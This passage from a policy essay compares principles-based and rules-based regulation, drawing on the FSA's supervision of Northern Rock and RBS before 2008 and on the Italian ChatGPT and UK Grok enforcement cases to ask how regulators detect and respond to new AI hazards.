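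Black calls the chance that the regulator will disagree with a firm's reading "interpretive risk". This risk can weaken compliance. In a hypothetical case, a safeguard costs £2 million, the fine for a breach is £10 million, and the regulator has a 40% chance of discovering that the safeguard is missing. If a rule requires the safeguard, leaving it out costs the firm £4 million on average, so complying is cheaper. Under a principle, the regulator must also conclude that the omission was a breach. If the firm puts the chance of that at 40% too, leaving the safeguard out costs only £1.6 million on average, and a firm that considers only the money will leave it out. A cautious firm might instead spend more than the regulator would have asked. Schuett and colleagues list both over-compliance and under-compliance among the possible effects of principles.

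Black describes seven paradoxes of principles-based regulation, each of which pairs an advantage with a way in which it can defeat itself.

| Paradox | The tension |
|---|---|
| Interpretive | General principles can acquire very specific meanings in practice |
| Communicative | Plain statements of purpose help some readers, but lawyers and regulators interpret them differently |
| Compliance | Firms may choose their own methods, but uncertainty pushes them towards cautious or identical ones |
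| Supervisory and enforcement | Principles need enforcement to be credible, but harsh enforcement makes firms demand detailed rules |
| Internal management | Principles give compliance departments more scope, but can overload them |
| Ethical | Principles can encourage ethical judgement, but firms may come to treat a breach as one more risk to manage |
| Trust | Principles can build trust between firms and regulators, but do not work unless some trust already exists |

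Several of these paradoxes slow the response to a new hazard. The interpretive paradox arises because officials settle on working interpretations that they never write into the rulebook. Black's example is the London Stock Exchange's junior market. Its rules did not state what share of a company the public must be able to buy, but in practice the exchange expected at least 10%. Established advisers knew this, but a newcomer to a regulated field, as many AI companies are, would have to ask or find out by getting it wrong.

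Guidance can close such gaps quickly, but it can also add to the confusion. The FSA explained its principle on treating customers fairly in so many speeches and papers that compliance staff and lawyers pored over each new speech for hints of a change. Firms that are unsure what the regulator will accept also tend to adopt similar systems, often from the same consultants. That spreads a good answer to a known problem, but it seems a poor way to discover new problems, because firms that copy each other will probably miss the same things.

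Someone inside the firm also has to notice the hazard and have the authority to act on it. Black cites a PwC survey in which 30% of financial institutions said their boards' incomplete acceptance or understanding of compliance was a significant hurdle. More than 40% said their systems for operational risk, which includes legal and compliance risk, were much less developed than those for market or credit risk. These figures are almost twenty years old and don't cover AI developers, but they suggest that a firm can have plenty of technical knowledge while the people responsible for compliance have too little authority to use it.

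Black replies to the critics that detailed rules don't necessarily avoid these problems. Compliance departments can be weak under any kind of rulebook, and firms also manage the risk of breaking precise rules. The paradoxes are therefore not a general argument for rules. Black also distinguishes between kinds of firm, drawing on the legal scholar Robert Baldwin. Negotiation over a principle suits firms that understand their obligations and intend to meet them. For a firm that neither knows nor cares, a bright-line rule and rapidly escalating sanctions work better, because the inspector can tell it what to do. The second premise therefore holds only for some firms, and a regulator facing a new industry may not yet know which ones.

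### Acting without new law

A broad duty lets a regulator act under its existing powers once it knows of a problem, though with AI it may have to learn of the problem from the firm or the press. The usual objection is that the regulator acts after the harm, as it did when British firms mis-sold personal pensions in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Those firms were already under broad duties to know their customers and recommend suitable products, which covered the mis-selling throughout. Black notes that the firms mis-sold pensions for years without any regulatory action before the Securities and Investments Board used those duties to make them review past sales. The duties helped to get compensation for the victims but did not prevent the mis-selling.

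The firms complained that the Board was applying its standards retrospectively. That complaint gets stronger the longer a regulator stays silent, so failing to object early can make later action harder. The Board had enough political support to go ahead, but Black warns that a less robust regulator might not, and cites Christine Parker's idea of a "compliance trap", in which regulators without political backing soften their approach to avoid conflict with firms. A regulator can also be too tough. If it punishes every mistaken reading of a principle, firms will ask for detailed rules to protect themselves, and the regime will become the rules-based kind that principles were meant to replace.

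Defenders have two good replies. First, a penalty after one harm can prevent another, because regulators choose cases partly to warn other firms. Second, formal enforcement comes late in the process. A principles-based regulator is supposed to begin with questions and negotiation, and it can issue guidance before anyone breaks the duty. The FSA also endorsed guidance written by trade associations. It called this guidance a "shield", not a "sword", meaning that following it gave a firm some protection, but the FSA would not use departure from it against the firm. Such guidance can appear quickly, but a firm willing to accept the risk can ignore it.

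Detailed rules can also come too late, since inspectors often discover a breach only after an accident. Whether a duty applies before or after harm depends on what it requires, not on how precisely the law words it. A broad duty to assess risks before launching a product and a precise requirement to get a licence both apply in advance. Two recent AI cases show how much the result depends on the powers that come with a duty.

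### Italy and ChatGPT, 2022 to 2026

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to process personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, whatever technology they use. It had been in force for more than four years when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used the regulation against the company as follows.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
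| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| 20 March 2023 | A data breach lets some users see the titles of other users' conversations |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante issues an emergency order against the processing of Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocks the service in Italy |
| 28 April 2023 | OpenAI restores the service after making changes |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante adopts a decision fining OpenAI €15 million, and announces it in December |
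| 21 March 2025 | The Court of Rome suspends the decision |
| 18 March 2026 | The court annuls it |

The first month of the Italian case is probably the best evidence from generative AI for the four-premise argument. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* dates the start of the case to 30 March 2023, ten days after the breach and four months after ChatGPT's launch. The case required no new legislation. Before restoring the service, OpenAI published fuller privacy information, let users object to the use of their data for training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply more than two years later.

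The breadth of the GDPR made this possible, but the Garante could act quickly because it had the power to order a temporary halt before deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. A regulator with the same broad duty but without that power would have had to finish its investigation first, which took another 19 months. The Garante's main complaint, as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports, was that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. Much of that training came before the launch, so the order could not reverse it.

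The penalty failed because the Court of Rome held that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI at all. PPC Land reports that OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time of the breach, which left each national authority free to act. During the investigation, however, the company set up a base in Ireland, and the GDPR normally gives the lead to the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment. The ruling was almost entirely procedural and did not clear OpenAI of the breach. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that the same court had suspended the fine a year earlier.

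The emergency order had already changed the service, so a defender of principles-based regulation can fairly say that losing the fine hardly mattered for users in 2023. The argument is less convincing about deterrence, because three years after the Garante stepped in, the case had produced no lasting penalty and no binding finding on whether the training was lawful. Other developers therefore learned little about what the duty required of them. A broad duty also leaves open who may enforce it, and a company can change who that is by moving its headquarters.

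### Ofcom, X and Grok, 2025 to 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It is available as a standalone service and through an account on his social network, X, where users can ask it to alter pictures. In late 2025 people began to use it to undress real women and children in photographs. Computer Weekly reports that the research group AI Forensics studied posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images.

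Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires social networks to assess the risk of illegal content and take steps against it. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and demanded a reply by 9 January, according to Mann's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (2026). On 12 January it opened a formal investigation. Ofcom is examining, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). The duty to update it applies before any harm occurs and relies on the firm to carry it out, as the second premise assumes.

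Ofcom responded within days of the first wave of images, so its recognition lag was short. The perimeter then got in its way. On 3 February Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot is outside the Act altogether if it meets three conditions:

- people can interact only with the chatbot, not with other users;
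- it does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers;
- it cannot generate pornographic content.

Even when the Act covers a chatbot, the duties on illegal content generally don't apply to an image that the chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet. Ofcom could investigate X if a user asked Grok for an illegal picture on X and the picture appeared in a public reply. But if the user got the same picture from the standalone Grok and kept it private, Ofcom could not investigate its creation and could only examine whether xAI was keeping children away from pornographic material.

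Parliament wrote the Act around what services do, without favouring any technology, but it still covered too little. Its categories were based on an internet where illegal material reached people through other users or search results. A service that makes the material on request fits neither category well.

The remedy came through several pieces of legislation. On 6 February it became a crime to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. Parliament had passed that offence in June 2025, but ministers did not bring it into force until then. It applies to the person who makes the request and does not require a chatbot company to assess or reduce risks. Later in February the government said it would extend the illegal-content duties to chatbots by amending a bill already before Parliament, which became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. New duties on companies can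 take years to apply in full. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, and Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, expects full implementation by mid-2027.

The investigation itself has been slow. Ofcom must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision if it finds a breach, and let the company respond before making a final decision. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) reports that on 14 October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom said it had reached the stage of deciding whether X had met its duties. The article also cites a Reuters finding that Grok was still generating sexualised images of people when users said the subjects had not consented.

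Ofcom's defenders can point to changes it obtained without a verdict. It disclosed new restrictions on Grok in October. It had also found that some users who had not verified their age could see pornography on X. X changed its systems to block them, and Ofcom then narrowed the investigation. By September Ofcom was relying on specific measures as well as the general duty. That month it told technology firms that within weeks they must have safeguards against the spread of illegal intimate images, including deepfakes. The broad duty let Ofcom start work at once and apply pressure, but it did not stop the first wave of images and never covered the standalone service.

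The Italian Garante's order was fast, but it led OpenAI to withdraw the whole service, including harmless uses, for four weeks. Ofcom tried to avoid that kind of disruption. It can ask a court to block a site, but it says that the law sets a high bar and that blocking could seriously affect freedom of expression. A power to suspend one feature, such as editing photographs of real people, would probably have suited the Grok case better than a complete block or a nine-month inquiry.

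### *From Principles to Rules*

Schuett and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, accept many of the objections and still favour starting with principles. They treat rules and principles as the ends of a spectrum and ask how specific each requirement should be, instead of choosing one style for a whole regime. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" is close to the principles end, while a requirement to test models for dangerous capabilities using a set protocol is close to the rules end.

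They propose setting the maximum level of detail for a requirement by asking whether regulators understand the risk well, whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, how important legal certainty is, and whether firms' incentives already match the public interest. A well-understood risk with a known remedy suits a specific rule. If firms' incentives conflict with the public interest, the regulator needs either specific rules or close oversight of how firms apply the principles.

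Four more questions help decide whether the legislature, the regulator or a body that writes voluntary standards should supply the detail. They are how much expertise and information each body has, how often the requirement will need updating and how hard that is, whether the body's incentives match the public interest, and whether a higher authority can supervise it. A requirement that needs to change every few months, for instance, should not be in an Act of Parliament.

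The chapter applies these questions to nine safety practices that the UK government listed in 2023, including dangerous-capability tests, security and the prevention of misuse. It recommends keeping the requirements for most of them fairly abstract for now. Test results, for example, depend heavily on how well the tester draws out what a model can do. The best technique differs between models, and developers usually know their own models best, so a detailed official protocol could quickly become obsolete. Reporting is a partial exception, because regulators can already specify the categories of information that developers should disclose.

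For the initial period, the chapter recommends that policymakers oblige frontier developers to follow high-level principles, make sure that regulators and independent third parties closely oversee how they do so, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. Oversight could include a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, which the developer would submit before release. Regulators might even have staff permanently in developers' offices. As good practices emerge and regulators become more capable, the requirements should become more specific. The chapter doesn't explain how a government would know when to make this change.

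Regulation can also move from specific requirements towards principles, as American nuclear regulation did from the 1990s, after the requirements had proved burdensome and had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident. But unlike AI regulators, American nuclear regulators started with more expertise than the industry, because nuclear technology came out of the US military.

The chapter does not defend principles without oversight. It supports the British approach only if Britain adopts all three recommendations, and Britain has adopted only parts of them. The white paper's five principles place no duty on developers. The inspection powers that the government proposed in October 2026 would supply some of the missing oversight.

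The recommendations also rest on seven assumptions from 2024, which have aged unevenly.

- **Risks are poorly understood and change quickly.** This still holds. AISI's estimates of progress on cyber tasks have gone out of date within months, and Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models during a review that began in late 2025.
- **Many safety practices are immature.** This is still true of tests for dangerous capabilities, and METR's trouble in measuring the longest tasks suggests that some are falling behind the models. It is less true of familiar harms, including the misuse of photographs.
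- **Developers are best placed to invent safety practices.** They still have the best access to their models. But outsiders contribute more than this implies, and the chapter itself credits METR with first developing the policies under which companies tie safeguards to capability thresholds.
- **Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.** Nothing suggests that this has changed, and the Grok case is consistent with it. As Schuett and colleagues admit, it is unclear which way this assumption points. Firms that can't be trusted to interpret a principle may also exploit loopholes in a rule.
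- **Regulators lack expertise and information.** This has become less true of the British state, because AISI now tests frontier models. It still seems true of many sector regulators. One of Mills's priorities is for the FCA to build AI-enabled supervision that can detect risks across the whole financial system.
- **Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.** This is the hardest to confirm. Judging a safety case is easier than designing the safeguards, but it still requires evidence that the regulator can check. A regulator that had seen only the redacted public version of METR's assessment of Anthropic could not have judged it properly.
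- **Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.** The chapter had in mind a handful of companies with millions of customers and valuations in the billions, and for them this still holds. It does not extend to the smaller firms that build agents on their models.

Schuett and colleagues say that a more rule-based approach might be better if adequate safeguards exist and policymakers can put them into words, if people outside the companies can innovate comparably, and if legal certainty is a key aim. Frontier AI as a whole probably still doesn't meet the first condition, but the hazard in the Grok case does. Regulators understood non-consensual sexual images well before 2025, and at least one remedy was easy to state: the system should refuse to undress real people. By the chapter's criteria, that hazard warranted a specific rule from the start.

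## What the 2008 financial crisis showed about principles

Schuett and colleagues would let AI developers work under broad principles only while a regulator closely oversees how they apply those principles. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) is the best-documented case of a regulator that relied on principles without enough oversight. Credit markets froze in August 2007, and by the end of October 2008 the government had rescued several banks that the FSA supervised, including Northern Rock and the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS).

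Principles-based regulation got much of the blame for the failure, but there are at least three possible explanations. The principles may have been too vague to restrain the banks, supervisors may have done too little to apply them, or nobody may have been responsible for dangers that built up across the banking system. All three could be partly true, but each has a different remedy.

### How the FSA meant to supervise banks

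The Financial Services Authority (FSA) put eleven principles at the head of its rulebook, including the duty to maintain adequate financial resources, and left each bank's managers to decide how to meet them. The FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), an inquiry into the regulator's own work as well as the bank's, explains how supervisors were supposed to score the risk from each firm by multiplying the potential harm by its probability. Every two years or so, they were also supposed to assess a large bank in depth, then send its board a letter on the risks and a risk mitigation programme, which listed actions to reduce them.

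Between assessments, the FSA practised "close and continuous" supervision, in which supervisors held scheduled meetings with the bank's senior managers to hear of new dangers. A separate department checked the bank's regular returns on its capital and liquidity (its ability to pay debts as they fall due) and reported any breach. In 2006 the FSA added a "regulatory dividend". A bank that had good controls and dealt openly with the FSA could expect fewer assessments, more reliance on its own managers, or even a lower capital requirement.

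This design left it largely to the banks to detect new hazards. The returns could reveal a breach of an existing limit, but if no limit covered a hazard, supervisors would learn of it only in a meeting or through their own analysis.

### Northern Rock

Northern Rock, a mortgage lender in Newcastle, raised most of its money from financial markets instead of savers. When those markets froze, it could not replace the loans it had to repay, and it turned to the Bank of England for help. The news set off a run in September 2007, with savers queuing outside branches until the Treasury guaranteed their deposits. The guarantees covered up to £51 billion of liabilities, according to the National Audit Office (2009). The government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

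The FSA's internal auditors then examined how it had supervised Northern Rock from January 2005 to August 2007. *The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports that supervisors held eight meetings with the bank, compared with an average of 43 for the five largest retail banks. None took place in 2005, five were on a single day, and two were telephone calls. The Birmingham Post's *FSA admits failings* reports that three heads of department were responsible for the bank in that time, and none had met with it.

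The supervisors had also done little analysis. In February 2006 an FSA panel lengthened the gap between Northern Rock's full assessments from two years to three. The FSA did not require supervisors to give the panel any financial analysis, and *Risk lessons from the FSA* (The CFO) reports that they supplied none. The FSA also set no risk mitigation programme, so it relied on the "close and continuous" meetings. *FSA's many failings* (Pollock, 2008) quotes the auditors' finding that the supervisors did not fully understand what "close and continuous" meant.

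The auditors named four failings: too little engagement with the bank, too little oversight by FSA managers, too few staff, and too little use of the risk information the FSA already had. Hiring more staff would not by itself have fixed the last failing.

When the Financial Services Authority (FSA) published the auditors' seven recommendations in March 2008, its board confirmed that it still supported "more principles-based regulation". *FSA Review of Northern Rock Supervision* (Varma) quotes the audit summary's view that the case was extreme and did not reflect general practice. *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse* (Langton, 2008) reports that Hector Sants, the chief executive, said it was impossible to judge whether better supervision would have changed the outcome. His caution is fair, since even supervisors who had understood the bank's funding might not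 have insisted on a change.

### RBS

RBS is stronger evidence against the design, because its supervisors mostly followed the design. In October 2007 a consortium led by RBS bought the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. RBS paid mainly with debt, most of it short-term. After the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, lenders would lend to RBS only overnight, and soon hardly even overnight. The government put £45.5 billion of capital into the bank. Three years later, that stake was worth about £20 billion.

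From the start of 2005 until RBS failed, a very small team of supervisors held 511 meetings with the bank, including 119 "close and continuous" meetings. The Financial Services Authority's review team found that the supervisors clearly departed from normal practice only once, when they failed to establish the bank's exact capital position in March 2008.

| Date | RBS supervision team, including managers |
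|---|---|
| January 2005 | 7 |
| October 2006 | 7.5 |
| September 2007 | 5 |
| October 2007 | 4.5 |
| October 2008 | 7 |
| June 2011 | 23 |

RBS had 226,400 employees in more than 50 countries at the end of 2007. For part of that year, one supervisor covered the investment banking businesses of both RBS and Barclays.

Supervisors did notice some of the dangers. In 2005 they identified the size and growth of RBS's commercial property lending as a key risk and considered capping its commercial lending. In line with the FSA's philosophy, they decided that growth targets were a matter for the bank's board and asked for better stress tests instead. RBS lost £32.5 billion on loans between 2007 and 2010, particularly on commercial property.

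The FSA also rewarded RBS with a regulatory dividend in 2006 and 2007. The number of issues in the bank's risk mitigation programme fell from 42 in 2005 to 16 in 2007. The FSA sent its 2007 letter on 25 October, about six weeks after the run on Northern Rock, and put off assessing the risks of the ABN AMRO purchase until the second half of 2008. RBS failed before the FSA could do that assessment.

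### Were the principles too vague?

The best evidence that vagueness made principles hard to enforce comes from RBS's bid for ABN AMRO. In April 2007, RBS received "two lever arch folders and a CD" of information from its target. FSA investigators later judged the bank's checks inadequate for the risks, but could not establish a breach of any rule or principle. No code defined adequate checks, and RBS had done about as much as bidders in hostile takeovers usually do. The lawyers also had to consider what the FSA had known and how it had responded at the time, so the regulator's earlier silence made later action harder, as it had with the mis-sold pensions.

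The Citigroup traders, by contrast, had done something unusual, and the FSA could fine the bank under two broad principles. A duty to take reasonable care seems to work better against a firm that departs from normal practice than against a dangerous practice that the whole industry shares.

The capital rules were detailed, so vagueness can't explain why RBS had so little capital. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, sets the standards on which national capital rules are based. The review team found no evidence that RBS had ever breached its minimum requirement. Yet under the stricter definitions that the Committee agreed in 2010, RBS's best-quality capital at the end of 2007 would have been about 2% of its risk-weighted assets. The new minimum was 4.5%, and the largest banks would need 9.5% in normal times to operate without restrictions. The earlier rules had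 counted weak forms of capital and set the requirement too low.

The liquidity rules had a similar fault. The British regime focused on sterling, while RBS borrowed heavily in other currencies. The review team estimated that in August 2008 the bank held between 18% and 32% of the liquid assets that the later international standard would require.

### Was supervision too thin?

The staffing figures and the Turner Review of March 2009 both support this explanation. Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in September 2008, wrote the review at the Chancellor's request. It found that some other countries devoted far more staff to supervising banks, and it barely mentioned principles-based regulation. Turner mainly blamed the belief that markets correct themselves and that a firm's managers are best placed to manage its risks. He told Parliament that supervisors had checked whether banks had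 the right procedures and systems, but had left it to management "to make fundamentally sensible decisions" (quoted in Black, 2010, *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*).

The FSA also used its scarce specialists badly. Under the older Basel rules, a bank counted a mortgage at half its value when working out how much capital it needed. It had to hold capital equal to 8% of that amount, so £100 million of mortgages required £4 million. The Basel II rules let a bank use its own statistical models to set the percentage of a mortgage's value that counted, if its regulator approved them. If a model produced a figure of 15% instead of 50%, the same mortgages required only £1.2 million.

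A bank the size of RBS could have more than a hundred such models. Checking them took up much of the FSA's specialist capacity in 2006 and 2007, and the review team judged that this work did not significantly improve the banks' resilience. The FSA approved Northern Rock's models in June 2007. The following month the bank announced a 30% increase in its interim dividend, less than two months before the run.

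Extra staff might just have checked more models. Well-informed supervisors also do not always act, as the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 confirmed. The review team ranked weak supervision below deficient capital and liquidity standards as a cause of RBS's failure. Limited supervision explains why nobody challenged RBS, but a stricter supervisor would still have enforced poor standards unless it was willing to go beyond them.

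### Did anyone watch the system as a whole?

Each bank can look safe when the banking system is not. Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least five fail in the same year is about 1 in 40 million. If all ten hold the same assets and depend on the same lenders, so that they fail together, that chance is 1 in 100. A supervisor who examines one bank at a time finds a 1% risk in both cases.

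Before 2008 no British authority had a clear duty to look for this kind of danger. The FSA shared responsibility for financial stability with the Treasury and the Bank of England, but neither its board nor the board's risk committee was responsible for assessing risks to the financial system. The review team found that one of the 61 major topics the board discussed between January 2006 and July 2007 concerned the soundness of banks, as did one of the 110 items in the chief executive's reports. The FSA did not rate any of the largest British banks as high-risk until May 2008.

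Officials had seen parts of the problem earlier. In 2003 the FSA published a paper acknowledging weaknesses in how it monitored liquidity. In April 2004 it decided not to consult on changes, partly because it was prioritising the new capital rules. That year the three authorities also identified gaps in their ability to deal with a failing bank, but did not treat the work as a priority, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock*.

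This explanation accounts best for the timing, because banks under very different regimes got into trouble within months of each other. It accounts less well for which banks failed. HSBC and Barclays took no capital from the British government, while RBS had chosen to hold less capital than its peers and rely more on short-term borrowing. The evidence suggests that shared exposure and poor standards made a crisis likely, and that weak supervision let some banks become especially vulnerable to it. Vague principles mattered most afterwards, when the FSA tried to hold people responsible.

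### Black on the rise and fall of principles

Black argues that principles-based regulation became popular partly for reasons unrelated to how well it worked. London and New York were competing for financial business, and British politicians advertised it as a lighter approach. It also promised a relationship of trust, in which regulators would state their goals clearly and firms would make a sincere effort to work out how to meet them.

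After the crisis the FSA stopped calling itself principles-based and adopted the label "outcomes-focused". The eleven principles stayed in the rulebook, but supervision changed, mainly for the large banks. The FSA began to question business strategies, test whether a bank's controls worked in practice and pursue senior individuals as well as firms. Sants remarked that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". Between October 2008 and January 2010 the FSA interviewed 332 candidates for influential posts in financial firms and rejected 25. Supervisory staff rose by 30%.

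Black concludes that the FSA was arguably not principles-based enough. The FSA ran an intrusive programme on treating customers fairly but never extended that approach to supervising banks' soundness. The share of enforcement cases based on principles alone was also rising before the crisis peaked, from 30% in 2006/07 to 44% in 2007/08.

She also found that the FSA's principles had little connection with its risk-scoring system, which a separate part of the organisation had developed. Supervisors used the principles when considering a penalty, not when deciding what to investigate. The duty to hold adequate financial resources therefore did not prompt anyone to ask early on whether RBS had them.

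The RBS inquiry complicates Black's argument. The same small teams had to supervise both the bank's treatment of customers and its soundness, and the review team concluded that the fairness programme had taken up a lot of their time while the threat to the bank's soundness was growing. Applying one principle intensively can leave too few people to apply the others. Black's claim is also hard to test, because a defender can always say that a failure happened because principles weren't fully applied.

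She is pessimistic about the future of the approach for a different reason: the crisis had destroyed the trust that it needs.

### Ford's three conditions

Cristie Ford, a Canadian legal scholar, gave a more hopeful answer in 2010. She had earlier written research for a Canadian government panel that recommended a more principles-based approach. She argued that the crisis discredited hands-off regulators rather than principles-based regulation itself. In her view, firms, regulators and others have to work out over time what a principle means in practice. If the regulator is not active and sceptical in this process, firms will interpret the principle in their own favour, and supervised responsibility will become self-regulation. Ford sets out three conditions for avoiding this.

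To act as a counterweight to the industry, regulators need enough staff, reliable information about what firms are doing, the expertise to examine that information independently, and enough confidence to doubt what firms tell them. Ford recommends regular compliance inspections and strong investigative powers. She also accepts that regulators will need quantitative specialists like those at banks to challenge firms' models.

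Regulators should also not assume that every innovation is beneficial. They should distinguish complexity that benefits customers or the economy from complexity that mainly produces fees or helps firms avoid oversight. Where a system is too complex for the available staff to supervise, Ford proposes "prophylactic rules", which are simple, deliberately strict limits that protect something essential until regulators can design a better method. Her main example is a firm capital requirement.

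Her third condition is diversity and independence, both among regulators and within the industry. British regulators and bankers had overlapping social circles, and banks paid the agencies that rated their securities. People with similar backgrounds and interests were likely to make the same mistakes and to trust the market to correct them. Ford would still have regulators hire people with industry experience, but would also have them look for people who think independently. She wants investors and other outsiders to help decide what principles require, and regulators to listen to dissenters when the rest of an industry is moving in one direction.

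The proposal for strict limits is a large concession to the critics of principles, because it rests on the idea that a crude rule can be better than a flexible duty when the regulator is weak. Canada's experience supports this idea. Its banks faced comparatively high capital requirements and a cap on assets relative to capital, and they came through the crisis better than most. Ford replies that this shows only that rigid limits were better than the unaccountable systems of the time, not that they are better than every flexible system regulators could devise.

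Her conditions are sensible, but the crisis did not test them because none of the regimes that failed came close to meeting them. The FSA had standing panels of consumers and practitioners, but these did not prevent the failure of Northern Rock, so formal consultation is not enough.

### The United States, where detailed rules also failed

The crisis began in American mortgages, even though American securities regulation relied on much more detailed rules than the FSA's. If principles had caused the crisis, countries with detailed rules should have escaped the worst of it.

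The comparison is an imperfect test because the United States had also loosened or withheld rules in important areas. Much of the trade in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other assets, was largely unregulated. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates securities firms, let the five largest independent investment banks calculate their capital with their own models. Its programme for supervising these banks had seven staff, who completed no inspections in 18 months. By the end of September 2008, Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Bear Stearns had been sold, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies supervised by the Federal Reserve.

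Two regulators with opposite reputations had thus made the same mistakes of relying on firms' models and assigning too few people to check them. American law also required regulators to step in when a bank's capital fell below fixed ratios, but such triggers don't work reliably if capital is measured poorly.

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, also had a broad power. The Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 directed it to prohibit mortgage lending practices it found unfair or deceptive. This power covered mortgage lenders generally, including many that were not banks, so the Fed did not face the perimeter problem that delayed British action on buy-now-pay-later credit.

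The Fed hardly used this broad power. In 2001 it lowered the interest-rate threshold above which a loan received the Act's specific protections, and added some restrictions on those loans. Lenders adjusted their rates and fees to stay below the thresholds. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that the rules covered only about 1% of subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit records). This was creative compliance with a bright-line rule, and the Fed could have used its broad power to deal with it.

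In July 2008 the Fed finally used its power to require lenders offering higher-priced mortgages to check that borrowers could repay them. The rule's main provisions took effect in October 2009. By then millions of borrowers were in arrears or had lost their homes.

The Fed first made major use of the power fourteen years after receiving it, although subprime lending was small for the first few of those years. A fairer starting point is about 2000, when Edward Gramlich, a member of the Fed's board, was already urging closer examination of abusive lenders. That still leaves a delay of about eight years, nearly all of it decision lag, because the Fed did not act in time even though it had the authority, its rules could reach the lenders, and it had been warned.

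### What carries over to AI

The dependence on banks' own risk models has a close parallel in AI. A bank used its model to estimate its losses, and its capital requirement depended on the estimate. An AI developer tests its own systems for dangerous capabilities, and the results help determine which safeguards it adopts. In both cases, the firm benefits from a favourable result.

A regulator's specialists can also spend their time checking that a firm ran its tests properly without asking whether the tests measure the right thing. AISI runs its own tests, which gives Britain partial protection against this that it lacked in 2007.

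AI also creates a risk of correlated exposure, since AI agents managing people's savings could all withdraw deposits at once if they run on the same model. After the crisis, Parliament made the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee responsible for monitoring the financial system as a whole and gave it power to direct other regulators. The 2023 white paper on AI proposed central monitoring of risks across sectors, but no comparable power to act on the findings.

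The main differences from banking leave AI regulators in a weaker position than the FSA. Every bank needed a licence, so the FSA knew which firms it was responsible for. Banks filed regular returns, and supervisors could demand further information or restrict a bank's business. British law requires neither a general licence to develop a frontier model nor regular reports on what the model can do.

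Bank supervisors also had a common unit of measurement. Once they knew that capital requirements were too low, they could raise the required percentage and tighten the definition of capital. Researchers have no equally settled measure of how dangerous an AI system is.

Finally, the state could lend to a failing bank and guarantee its deposits. This was extremely expensive, but it protected savers after supervision had failed. For some AI hazards, such as the theft of medical records, no similar rescue is possible.

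## How a regulator finds out about a new risk

In 2007, banks filed regular returns on their capital and liquidity, so the FSA at least had figures to study. The FCA regulates around 50,000 firms and collects no comparable return on their AI systems. It has to learn about new AI hazards from meetings, surveys, complaints and trials, and from people outside the firms it regulates, such as government testers and the developers of the models. The recognition lag depends on which of these sources reveals the hazard first.

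### Meetings with firms

On 15 October 2025, officials from the FCA and the Bank of England told MPs how they watch for AI risks. According to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), David Geale, the FCA's executive director for payments and digital finance, said he would not expect supervisors to look at individual models, because "they are not coders". Supervisors look instead at what a firm designed a product to do, what controls it has, and what results its customers get. If those results go wrong, the firm has to correct them and find the cause. Geale did not think the FCA itself could spot a rogue piece of data in a model.

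A supervisor can catch many problems this way without understanding the technology. The FCA has taken enforcement action over a short-term lender's algorithm because the lender did not adequately understand how it worked and the results for customers were poor. It also found that banks were not explaining savers' options clearly and pressed them to improve, and many customers then moved their money to better accounts. But the supervisor sees poor results only after customers have experienced them. Bad pension advice from an AI system in 2026 might look harmless until the customer retires.

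The amount of contact also varies widely. The FCA talks to larger firms about AI applications before they go ahead, but it can't do this with all 50,000 firms it regulates. When an MP asked whether the regulators had ever told a firm that its management was not handling AI adequately, Geale knew of no such case. He said firms were adopting AI cautiously, which may well explain this, but supervisors who were missing problems would also know of no such case.

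The Bank of England has since made AI a supervisory priority for 2026, with more discussion of it in meetings with firms, according to JD Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026). The Bank also runs an AI Consortium with the FCA, where people from industry discuss new uses and risks. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) state that members' views are not those of their institutions. That probably makes discussion franker, but a supervisor can't treat a member's remark as a disclosure by the firm.

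A regulator can learn from meetings only what the firm itself knows. Officials told the MPs that about 34% of firms claimed a full understanding of the AI they used, and 46% a partial one. One of the MPs, Chris Coghlan, had audited an investment bank's models of mortgage-backed products in 2007. He recalled that he "didn't have a clue what was in those models" and suspected that almost nobody at the bank did either.

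### The survey

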